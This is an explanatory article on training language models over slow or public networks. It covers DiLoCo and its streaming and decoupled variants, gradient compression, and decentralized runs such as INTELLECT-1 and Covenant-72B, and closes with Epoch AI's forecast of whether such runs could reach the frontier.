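Engineers had used versions of this idea since the 1990s without a proof that m nodes would be m times as good as one. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved this for strongly convex problems, where the error is shaped like a single bowl. After T steps, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/(m × T), just as it does when the nodes average at every step, provided H stays below roughly √(T/m). For a million steps on 8 nodes, that is about 350, although the formula leaves out constants and shows only how H may grow. The proof works because the nodes start each stretch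 from the same point and can't drift far apart in H small steps. The limit on the squared distance between them grows with the squares of H and the learning rate.

A neural network's error function is not convex. It has many valleys, and averaging two good models from different valleys can produce a bad one. For non-convex problems, Stich cited a proof that allowed H to grow only as T^(1/4) / m^(3/4), which is about 7 in the same example. Theory therefore gave little reason to expect that a language model would tolerate hundreds of steps between exchanges.

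### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo adds a second optimizer to local SGD. An inner optimizer trains each copy of the model, and an outer optimizer updates the shared version. If θ is the shared list of parameters, one round goes as follows.

1. Every node copies the shared parameters, so θᵢ = θ.
2. Each node takes H steps on its own data with the inner optimizer, AdamW. This is the usual optimizer for language models. It adjusts the step for each parameter according to that parameter's recent gradients, and stores two extra numbers per parameter to do so.
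3. Each node calculates how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. Researchers call this difference a pseudo-gradient or outer gradient, because the next steps treat it like a gradient although it sums up hundreds of updates.
4. The nodes average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m.
5. The outer optimizer applies SGD with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past differences:

v ← μ × v + Δ

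θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

Only step 4 uses the slow network. The message is as long as an ordinary gradient, with one number per parameter, but the nodes send it only once every H training steps.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four nodes move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.90. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.10, which average 0.10, so local SGD would set the parameter to 0.90. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum μ of 0.9. In the first round v is 0.10, the step is 0.7 × (0.10 + 0.09) = 0.133, and the parameter becomes 0.867. If the next round gives the same average difference, the step grows to 0.19. The shared model thus moves faster in directions where the nodes keep moving it the same way. This speedup mattered in the paper's experiments, where plain averaging did poorly.

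### The 2023 experiment

Douillard's team trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. For the main test, they trained a 150-million-parameter model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued with DiLoCo on 8 nodes for another 64,000. The nodes exchanged data every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total.

The team measured quality by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 15 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. The table compares DiLoCo with three other ways of continuing to train the same starting model.

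| Method | Exchanges between nodes | Time | Computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism on 8 nodes, batch 8 times as large | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo on 8 nodes | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One node, 8 times as many updates | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data parallelism with the same computation and 1/500 of the communication. But making the batch 8 times as large is not a very efficient way to use 8 times the computation. The last row shows that one node that used the same computation for more updates got a better model, though it took 8 times as long. Douillard and colleagues listed lower efficiency in computation and data among the method's limitations.

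Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When each node missed half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by about 2 percent. Performance was similar whether all nodes had the same mix of text or each had a different kind.

Adding nodes beyond the first 8 helped much less. Going from one node to 8 lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but going from 8 to 64, which again multiplied the computation by 8, lowered it only to 14.96. The models were also tiny for the time, about a thousandth the size of the leading ones.

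### Smaller messages

Later methods also shrink each exchange, most simply by using fewer bits per number. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut each entry of the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 4, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so each entry becomes plus or minus a power of two. The nodes still add up the entries they receive at 32-bit precision, so rounding errors don't build up in the sum. The paper's experiments, with models of up to about a billion parameters, showed no loss of quality.

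Four bits seem to be close to the limit for plain rounding. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. (The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a small percentage change in loss is a larger one in perplexity.)

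A node can also use top-k sparsification, sending only the k entries that changed most, along with their positions, and treating the rest as zero. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues found that dropping entries did clearly worse than rounding them, especially when the node dropped them at random.

Their algorithm had no way to recover what a node left out, which may explain part of that result. Epoch AI describes the usual remedy, called error feedback. The node keeps a record e of everything that compression has removed so far and adds it to the next message:

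message = compress(Δ + e)

e ← Δ + e − message

Suppose that compression rounds to whole units and that a parameter moves by 0.3 units in every round. Without error feedback, the node sends 0 every time, and the movement never reaches the other nodes. With error feedback, the node carries the unsent 0.3 into the second round, where the total of 0.6 rounds to 1. After ten rounds the node has sent 3 units, the correct total. Small but steady changes therefore arrive late instead of getting lost. The node has to store one more number per parameter to do this.

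### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, all nodes stop every H steps and send the entire model at once. They send little data on average, but they need a fast link during the exchange, and their chips sit idle until it ends. Streaming DiLoCo, the method described in the 2025 paper, addresses both problems.

First, it divides the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanges one fragment at a time. Each fragment is still exchanged every H steps, so the total amount of data stays the same, but the peak amount sent at once falls by a factor of 8 for a model with 24 layers.

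Second, the nodes keep computing while the data travels. A node sends its difference for one fragment and keeps training for a few steps. When the average arrives, the node applies the outer step to the older version of the fragment and blends the result with its own newer values. A delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers recommend no more than 5, because a longer delay saved little more time.

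The Streaming DiLoCo paper tests the full method on a model with a billion parameters and 25 billion tokens of text, with H = 100. Data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and reached a loss of 2.67. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, 400 times less, and reached 2.66. The longer interval between synchronizations accounts for a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number accounts for the remaining factor of 4. The paper estimates that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 0.67 hours on an infinitely fast network.

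The main experiments used only two copies of the model, where splitting does the least harm. The paper's title refers to a "distributed free lunch", which is nearly accurate for two copies. The researchers said the most needed next work was finding out how to increase the number of copies while keeping the total amount of data the same.

### The 5,000-year example with DiLoCo

In Epoch AI's example, home computers would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, because the exchange for each of the 235,000 updates would take about 8.3 days at 60 Mbps. DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers change this calculation.

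1. With one exchange every 500 updates, the run needs 235,000 / 500 = 470 exchanges.
2. At 8.3 days each, they take 3,900 days, or about 11 years.
3. With 4 bits per number instead of 32, in both directions, each exchange takes an eighth as long, or about 25 hours.
4. The 470 exchanges then take about 490 days, or 1.3 years.

This counts only communication time and ignores any loss of quality. Training such a model takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also take some 200 GPUs 1.3 years at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3. If communication and computation overlapped perfectly, a network with that much computing power would never have to wait for data. A larger network would finish the arithmetic sooner but would still need 1.3 years for the exchanges, unless its members had faster connections. At 600 Mbps, the exchanges would take seven weeks.

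The arithmetic depends on methods that worked for small models also working for one with 671 billion parameters, and none of these experiments combined 500-step intervals with 4-bit numbers near that size. The evidence on long intervals is mixed. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that longer ones harmed larger models less. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by contrast, an interval of 100 steps worked about as well as data parallelism, but 1,000 steps made models of 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters noticeably worse while hardly affecting one of 160 million. The smallest model also trained on different text, so size may not be the whole explanation. The best interval may also change during a run, and *AutoLoCo* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts it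 as training proceeds.

Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need between sites for the chips to spend half their time computing. Data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7. A limit of 10 gigabits per second, the level in the 2006 American rule on connecting equipment, would have blocked data parallelism for this model but not DiLoCo.

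### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every node to take part in every exchange, so if one node fails or runs slowly, the others wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement.

The team calls the nodes learners. A separate program, the syncer, holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips. The model consists of 24 fragments, and at each step the syncer handles one of them:

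1. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments the minimum was one.
2. It then waits a little longer for others, but only as long as this delays nobody. The team calls this the grace window.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and averages their changes. Each learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, times the number of tokens per step. A learner that processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps therefore counts four times as much, and one that has failed counts for nothing.
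4. It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment back, while the learners continue training.

A learner that returns after a short failure resumes with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long failure, it copies the current state from another learner.

To test this, the team trained on thousands of real chips and simulated the failures of a much larger system. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so one of 1.2 million chips fails every 26 seconds. Conventional training that can continue without its broken parts did useful work 58 percent of the time. With 8 learners the figure was 88 percent, because a failure stopped only an eighth of the system. A model with 5 billion parameters trained under these conditions averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for conventional training without failures.

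The same design lets different kinds of chips work together. The team combined two types of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest learners 18 percent slower than the fastest, and added random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all 8 learners, the chips were busy 84 percent of the time and the model averaged 54.4 on the text tests. When it waited for only one, the chips were busy all the time, but the score fell to 51.4 because most updates drew on a single learner. The grace window kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 55.3.

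Learners can also join partway through. One experiment started with 4 learners and used as many as 16 for part of the run, while keeping total computation constant. Training time fell by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality. This lets a developer use old chips, or chips available only at night, that would otherwise have been too slow or too unreliable to include.

The largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters, and it matched the scores of one trained with data parallelism. The results for the 5-billion-parameter model were less even after further training to follow instructions. The Decoupled DiLoCo version scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4 for the conventional one, but 35.4 against 23.8 on a mathematics test. Differences in both directions suggest noise more than a systematic weakness. Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges each fragment every 24 steps, instead of every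 500 as in the 2023 version, so it needs much more bandwidth. It is designed more to keep very large systems running through failures than to work over home connections.

### What extra copies cost

In the 2023 experiment, each additional node added data and computation, so the effect of splitting the training cannot be isolated from the results. Charles and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed for each model size, at 20 tokens per parameter, whether one copy processed all of it or 8 copies shared it. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies, exchanging updates every 30 steps, and searched for the best learning rates and batch sizes in each case. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to 4 copies.

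The table gives the change in loss compared with data parallelism. A plus sign means that DiLoCo was worse.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

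Using more copies of the model makes DiLoCo's results worse, but the penalty is smaller for larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo starts to outperform data parallelism at about 2.4 billion parameters. With four, the penalty falls from 2.0 to 0.3 percent as models grow, then stays at that level up to 10 billion parameters. This plateau may be real, or the predicted settings for the two largest models may have been slightly off.

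DiLoCo with a single copy of the model saves no communication, but it beats data parallelism at every model size because the outer momentum step helps by itself. A developer with one large cluster can use that step too, so the fairest measure of how much splitting worsens training is the gap between one copy and several. That gap is 1.5 percent at 2.4 billion parameters and 8 copies.

A percentage increase in loss is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI converted it into compute. It estimated from these results that going from 1 node to 8 is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. This figure can be checked against the single-copy runs, in which loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.096). With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes 120N², so compute grows with the square of model size. At 550 million parameters, 8 copies had a 2.0 percent higher loss than one copy. A single copy would have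 reached that higher loss with a model about 1.23 times smaller, and so with about 1.5 times less compute. The same calculation gives a factor of about 2.3 for the smallest model and 1.35 for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, so Epoch AI's figure is a fair middle value but probably too pessimistic for large models.

Epoch AI then extended the figure to 10,000 nodes. Multiplying by 8 about 4.4 times gives 10,000, and 1.5 multiplied by itself 4.4 times gives 6, so training on 10,000 nodes would take 6 times as much computation for the same quality. Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it does depend heavily on the formula. Charles and colleagues fitted a law for both variables,

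L = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × m^(0.0116)

where L is the loss and m the number of copies. The law implies a factor of 1.6 for 8 copies and about 9 for 10,000. It also assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, which the table contradicts, and formulas without that assumption predicted the held-out results better. The measurements behind all of these formulas stop at 8 copies.

Two mechanisms explain much of the penalty. The first is that the copies' updates point in different directions. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the pseudo-gradients of different learners are almost at right angles to each other. Averaging m of them gives a vector shorter than each by a factor of √m, so with 16 learners the shared model would move only a quarter as far. The paper corrects for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised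 the average score on the text tests from 52.7 to 54.5. Even so, 16 learners did slightly worse than 8, mainly on tests with images.

The other mechanism is that dividing a fixed batch among more copies leaves each with less data, which makes its steps noisier. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) calls the loss of quality from extra copies the method's central difficulty, and adjusts the inner optimizer to suit these small batches. Developers can also enlarge the total batch, which also reduces the number of updates that must run in sequence. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size for 8 copies is about twice that for one.

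*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested low-communication methods with up to 128 copies of a model, though only at a size of 178 million parameters. All the methods got worse as copies were added, but a better rule for combining the copies recovered part of the lost performance. That rule's advantage over plain DiLoCo grew from 0.9 percent with one copy to 5.8 percent with 128. The penalty for splitting training therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the number of nodes, and it has been falling, so an estimate based on the 2025 algorithm could easily be too high a few years later.

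### Memory on each node

DiLoCo reduces the data sent between nodes, but every node must still hold the whole model. In ordinary training with AdamW, a node stores three numbers per parameter, or 12 bytes at 32-bit precision. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and the outer momentum, which makes five numbers, or 20 bytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU can therefore hold a model of about 4 billion parameters, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

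Streaming DiLoCo keeps the extra two numbers in the computer's ordinary memory and loads only the fragment it needs onto the GPU, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 2 percent more GPU memory than in ordinary training. The other 12 bytes per parameter still take up GPU memory. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, they come to about 8 terabytes, or 100 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Lower precision would reduce this, but the mixture-of-experts design does not, because each node trains all 671 billion parameters.

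The home computers in the 5,000-year example therefore could not have run DiLoCo on this model, however fast their connections were. Each node would have to be a small cluster that splits the model among its own chips over fast internal links. The 10,000 nodes in the estimate would contain a million GPUs if each were a cluster of this kind. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs would make about 20 such nodes, close to the numbers researchers have tested.

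Machines too small to hold the whole model could take part only if it were split between them, and under such model parallelism they would have to exchange data far more often. Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether tensor and pipeline parallelism can achieve communication savings like DiLoCo's. Until they do, the smallest node that can join a training run grows in proportion to the model.

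## Models trained over the public internet

Since 2024, several groups have used DiLoCo and similar methods to train language models on machines scattered around the world. Two of the largest runs were INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024, and Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026. Even these were small, peaking at roughly 100 to 200 GPUs. In both, the GPUs spent more than 80 percent of their time computing, so slow connections were not a serious obstacle at that scale.

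### Folding@home

People pooled strangers' computers long before anyone tried to train a language model this way. SETI@home began in 1999 and used volunteers' machines to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *GPT@home*, an essay by the decentralized AI startup Gensyn, more than 5 million computers took part. Folding@home followed in 2000 with simulations of how proteins move.

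A protein simulation calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats, so each step depends on the one before. Simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on one computer. The project's founders therefore replaced one long simulation with many short ones that start from different shapes, and combined the results into a statistical map of how the protein moves. The short simulations, called work units, are independent of each other, so a volunteer's computer contacts the server only to fetch a work unit and to return the result tens of minutes to a few days later.

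When Folding@home turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) estimated its peak at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, five times that of Summit, then the fastest traditional supercomputer. They counted about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores over three days, and cautiously assumed each was slower than a model released before 2015. Epoch AI uses a less cautious figure of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

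Kryś and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as computing power for AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Folding@home's computers never had to exchange results with one another, and most of them could not have held a large model in memory. The project does show how many machines a popular cause can attract.

### INTELLECT-1

The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run lasted 42 days and used computing power from 30 companies and individuals, each of which Prime Intellect had to approve. It started with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14 at a time, on three continents. Each node was a data-center server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, the type Meta used for Llama 3, so the network had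 112 GPUs at its peak.

Each node held a full copy of the model and trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. The nodes then exchanged their changes at 8 bits per number over connections of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. When all the nodes were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds, so the nodes spent 96 percent of their time computing. The median rose to 382 seconds when some nodes were in Europe and 469 seconds when the network also included Asia, which lowered the share of time spent computing to 86 and 83 percent.

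On a typical home connection, the exchanges would have taken longer than the training. Each node had to send about 160 billion bits (10 billion parameters at 8 bits each, doubled because of how the averaging works), which would take about 44 minutes at 60 Mbps.

The internet also caused problems that data centers rarely have. Fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. The nodes passed their data around a ring, so the slowest link delayed them all. A program kept measuring the connections and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The system dropped any node that had been silent for six seconds, and the rest continued. But when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. New nodes needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the current state, and the others paused during the download.

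The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was mediocre. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where guessing gives 25 percent. Two of Meta's first Llama models, from early 2023, were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. The one with 7 billion parameters scored 35.1 percent and the one with 13 billion scored 46.9. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3 percent, below the Llama models' scores of 78.2 and 81.1.

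These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the models also differed in data and design. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute, so on that comparison decentralization reduced capability only slightly. Kryś and colleagues note that the early projects focused more on proving that global training was possible than on getting the best model.

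### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a model seven times as large. The startup Covenant AI organized the run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Anyone could join without approval, but each node was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are newer and faster than the H100. At least 70 different participants contributed over the course of the run.

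| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Nodes at one time | Up to 14 | Up to 20, average 16.9 |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | 8 or more B200s |
| Training between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Time per exchange | 7.8 minutes (three continents) | 70 seconds |
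| Share of time spent computing | 83% | 94.5% |

An open network has to detect participants who do poor work or none. A program called a validator tested each contribution on small samples of text, measuring how much it improved the model's predictions. The validator also compared the improvement on text assigned to the node that sent the contribution with the improvement on other text. A node whose contribution helped more with the other text had probably copied someone else's work, so it received a negative score. The validator chose up to 20 contributions per round from an average of 24 active nodes, so a replacement was usually ready when a node dropped out.

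The nodes exchanged data more often than in INTELLECT-1 but compressed it much more. From every 4,096 entries, a node sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Error feedback carried most of the omitted data into later rounds.

The reported exchange time of 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the reported bandwidth. A compressed message for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second. Each node also had to download the selected messages, and 20 of them would take more than ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second. At those speeds the GPUs would have computed for about 61 percent of the time, so the real connections were probably several times faster.

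This way of exchanging data also becomes harder as a network grows, because each node downloads every selected message. With 1,000 contributors, each node would download 2 terabytes per round. In INTELLECT-1's ring, the amount each node sends hardly depends on the number of nodes.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others trained in ordinary data centers: K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

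| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND), FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B came close to Llama 2 with little more than half the compute, but it had newer data and finished training on a selection of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the model, after about 1 trillion tokens, scored 61.1 on MMLU. That was below both other models, so its lead appeared only near the end of training. Nobody trained the same model on the same data in a single data center, which would have directly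 measured the loss in performance from training over the internet. The results make a very large loss unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

The run still had central points of control. The validator decided whose work counted, and all messages passed through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, although some startups were aiming for it.

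### Nodes too small to hold the model

Every node in these two runs held the whole model, which most privately owned computers cannot do. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers among the nodes. The nodes must then exchange data far more often, but communication becomes less of a bottleneck as models get wider, because the computation grows faster than the data passed between nodes.

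In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues called this the square-cube law and tested it on GPUs connected at 500 megabits per second. The GPUs were busy 32 percent of the time with a width of 4,096 numbers per token, and 82 percent with a width of 12,288, the same as GPT-3's. Adding a 100-millisecond delay, about what one would expect between continents, reduced these figures to 15 and 60 percent.

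A pipeline normally stops when any node fails. In SWARM, several nodes hold the same layers, and each node can send its results to any node that holds the next layers. Faster nodes get more work, and if one disappears, the others with the same layers take over. Nodes also move to whichever part of the pipeline is falling behind. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real node departures and arrivals, this kept the system at 96 percent of its best possible speed, compared with 83 percent when nodes did not move.

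The team then trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 T4s, a cheap type of GPU, rented from a cloud provider that could take them back at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 128 much faster GPUs. However, groups of 16 layers shared parameters, so the model had only 1 billion parameters but needed as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion. With ordinary layers, the T4s ran at less than half their best speed. Even with sharing, they needed an upload speed of about 320 megabits per second to stay busy, five times that of a typical home connection.

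Compressing the data that passes between layers is harder than compressing gradients, because each layer builds on the last and errors can multiply. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), from the startup Pluralis Research, describes a method that restricts the model so that this data can be compressed without error. Pluralis first called the method Protocol Models. For example, if a list of three numbers is always a multiple of (1, 2, 2), a node can send 5 instead of (5, 10, 10), and the receiver can recover the list exactly.

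In the real method, a layer's result for one token is a list h of 4,096 numbers. Part of it depends only on the token and its position in the text, and every node can look this part, f, up for itself. The training method forces the rest, h − f, to stay within a space of 40 dimensions. All nodes have the same table U, with 4,096 rows and 40 columns, which describes that space. The sender calculates

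c = (h − f) × U

and transmits the 40 numbers in c. The receiver recovers the original as

h = c × Uᵀ + f

where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The same table compresses the signals that travel backward through the model. For a text of 1,024 tokens at 16 bits per number, the message shrinks from 67 million bits to 0.66 million. At 80 Mbps, it takes 8 milliseconds instead of 0.84 seconds.

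With this method, a 2-billion-parameter model processed 592 tokens per second over simulated 80 Mbps links, compared with 603 over data-center links and 36 over the 80 Mbps links without compression. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in four regions, with links of 60 to 350 Mbps. It learned as fast as on GPUs in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower. This partly answers the question of whether pipeline parallelism can save as much communication as DiLoCo does for data parallelism.

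The transmission is exact, but the restriction changes the model. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no harm from it, though the model they trained on the full amount of data recommended for its size had only 640 million parameters. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls their method intrusive because it requires a modified optimizer and forces all layers into one common space. The newer method lets each part of the pipeline learn its own space.

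Pipelines also reduce the gradient exchange, because each node needs to average gradients only for the layers it holds. If home computers split the model in the 5,000-year example into 100 equal parts, each exchange would take 2 hours instead of 8 days. DiLoCo could reduce the total time further, but nobody has shown that all these methods work together on a model of that size.

### Reinforcement learning and INTELLECT-2

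The models described so far learned by predicting text. After this stage, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successful ones. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is embarrassingly parallel, like Folding@home's simulations.

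In 2025, Prime Intellect used volunteers' machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes how these machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems while a central cluster calculated all the updates to the model. In each round, the machines produced 16 answers to each of 256 problems. Generating the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so a developer with one cluster could carry out a project more than five times as large as its cluster could handle alone.

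The machines that generate answers need less memory than those that train. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while ordinary training takes 384 gigabytes at 12 bytes per parameter. The generating machines also upload very little. Even if all 4,096 answers ran to 10,000 tokens each, the text would total less than 200 megabytes, while a single 32-bit gradient is 128 gigabytes.

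The large transfer goes the other way, because every machine must download the updated model. Sending its 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Meanwhile, the machines could keep working with a version two rounds old. In an earlier test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, even a delay of four rounds did no harm. Each round took about 22 minutes, so a machine with a connection of 100 megabits per second would need nearly four rounds to download each new version.

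Checking the volunteers' work also takes fairly little computation. Each machine submitted a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. A validator could process a finished answer all at once instead of one token at a time, so it could check the fingerprint up to 100 times faster than the machine produced the answer. The system assigned the problems so that nobody could choose only easy ones.

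INTELLECT-2 demonstrated the logistics of decentralized training more successfully than it improved the model. The model's score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralization was the cause. Prime Intellect used a centralized setup to train the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

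### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute behind the leading AI models was growing about fivefold a year. In December 2025, the largest decentralized runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones, such as the run for xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of about four each year, and Epoch AI estimates that it would close in five and a half years.

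Epoch AI considers much larger runs technically feasible. It calculates that INTELLECT-1's network could have trained a model 8 times as large if the machines had sent fewer numbers and used fewer bits for each, and that it could have doubled the size again if they had kept computing while exchanging data. Because the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, the first step would allow 64 times as much compute and the second another 4 times. Together they would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat less than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Epoch AI expects further improvements to make training at the frontier possible, but acknowledges that some of the methods may not work at that scale or in combination.

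Epoch AI doubts whether anyone can gather enough chips, although plenty exist. It counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware worldwide (computing power expressed as a number of H100 chips), while the largest data centers had about 300,000 each. But most of this hardware belongs to companies that have their own uses for it, so Epoch AI looked at how much computing power earlier networks had attracted.

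- A network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, if all of its computing power were usable for training. This is about the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023.
- Bitcoin's computers and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt of power and could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the frontier in 2025.

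The Bitcoin figure indicates how much investment financial rewards can attract. Bitcoin's specialized chips cannot train AI models, so a training network would have to persuade people to buy new hardware. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that with the right incentives, such a network could outgrow any centralized facility. But Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in the field had raised only about $145 million, roughly 0.5% of the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

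From these two examples, Epoch AI infers that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says this could sustain the current growth for 3 to 6 years. If compute grows 20 times a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Overall, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

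Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data center. This figure makes networks that train over the internet look closer to the frontier than they were. The batch size and timing that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 20 nodes, nearly 4,000 times less than the data center. Epoch AI's own estimate that Folding@home's peak speed was 30 times that of today's networks also fits the lower number.

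Covenant-72B supports the view that chips are scarcer than bandwidth. Its model was 7.2 times as large as INTELLECT-1, close to the factor of 8 that Epoch AI had calculated, but it trained on only slightly more text. The organizers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer nodes took part than they had planned. Total compute was 8 times that of INTELLECT-1 about 16 months earlier, a growth rate of a little under 5 times a year. That is much slower than the earlier trend and about the same as growth at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but at that rate the gap with the frontier would stay about the same.

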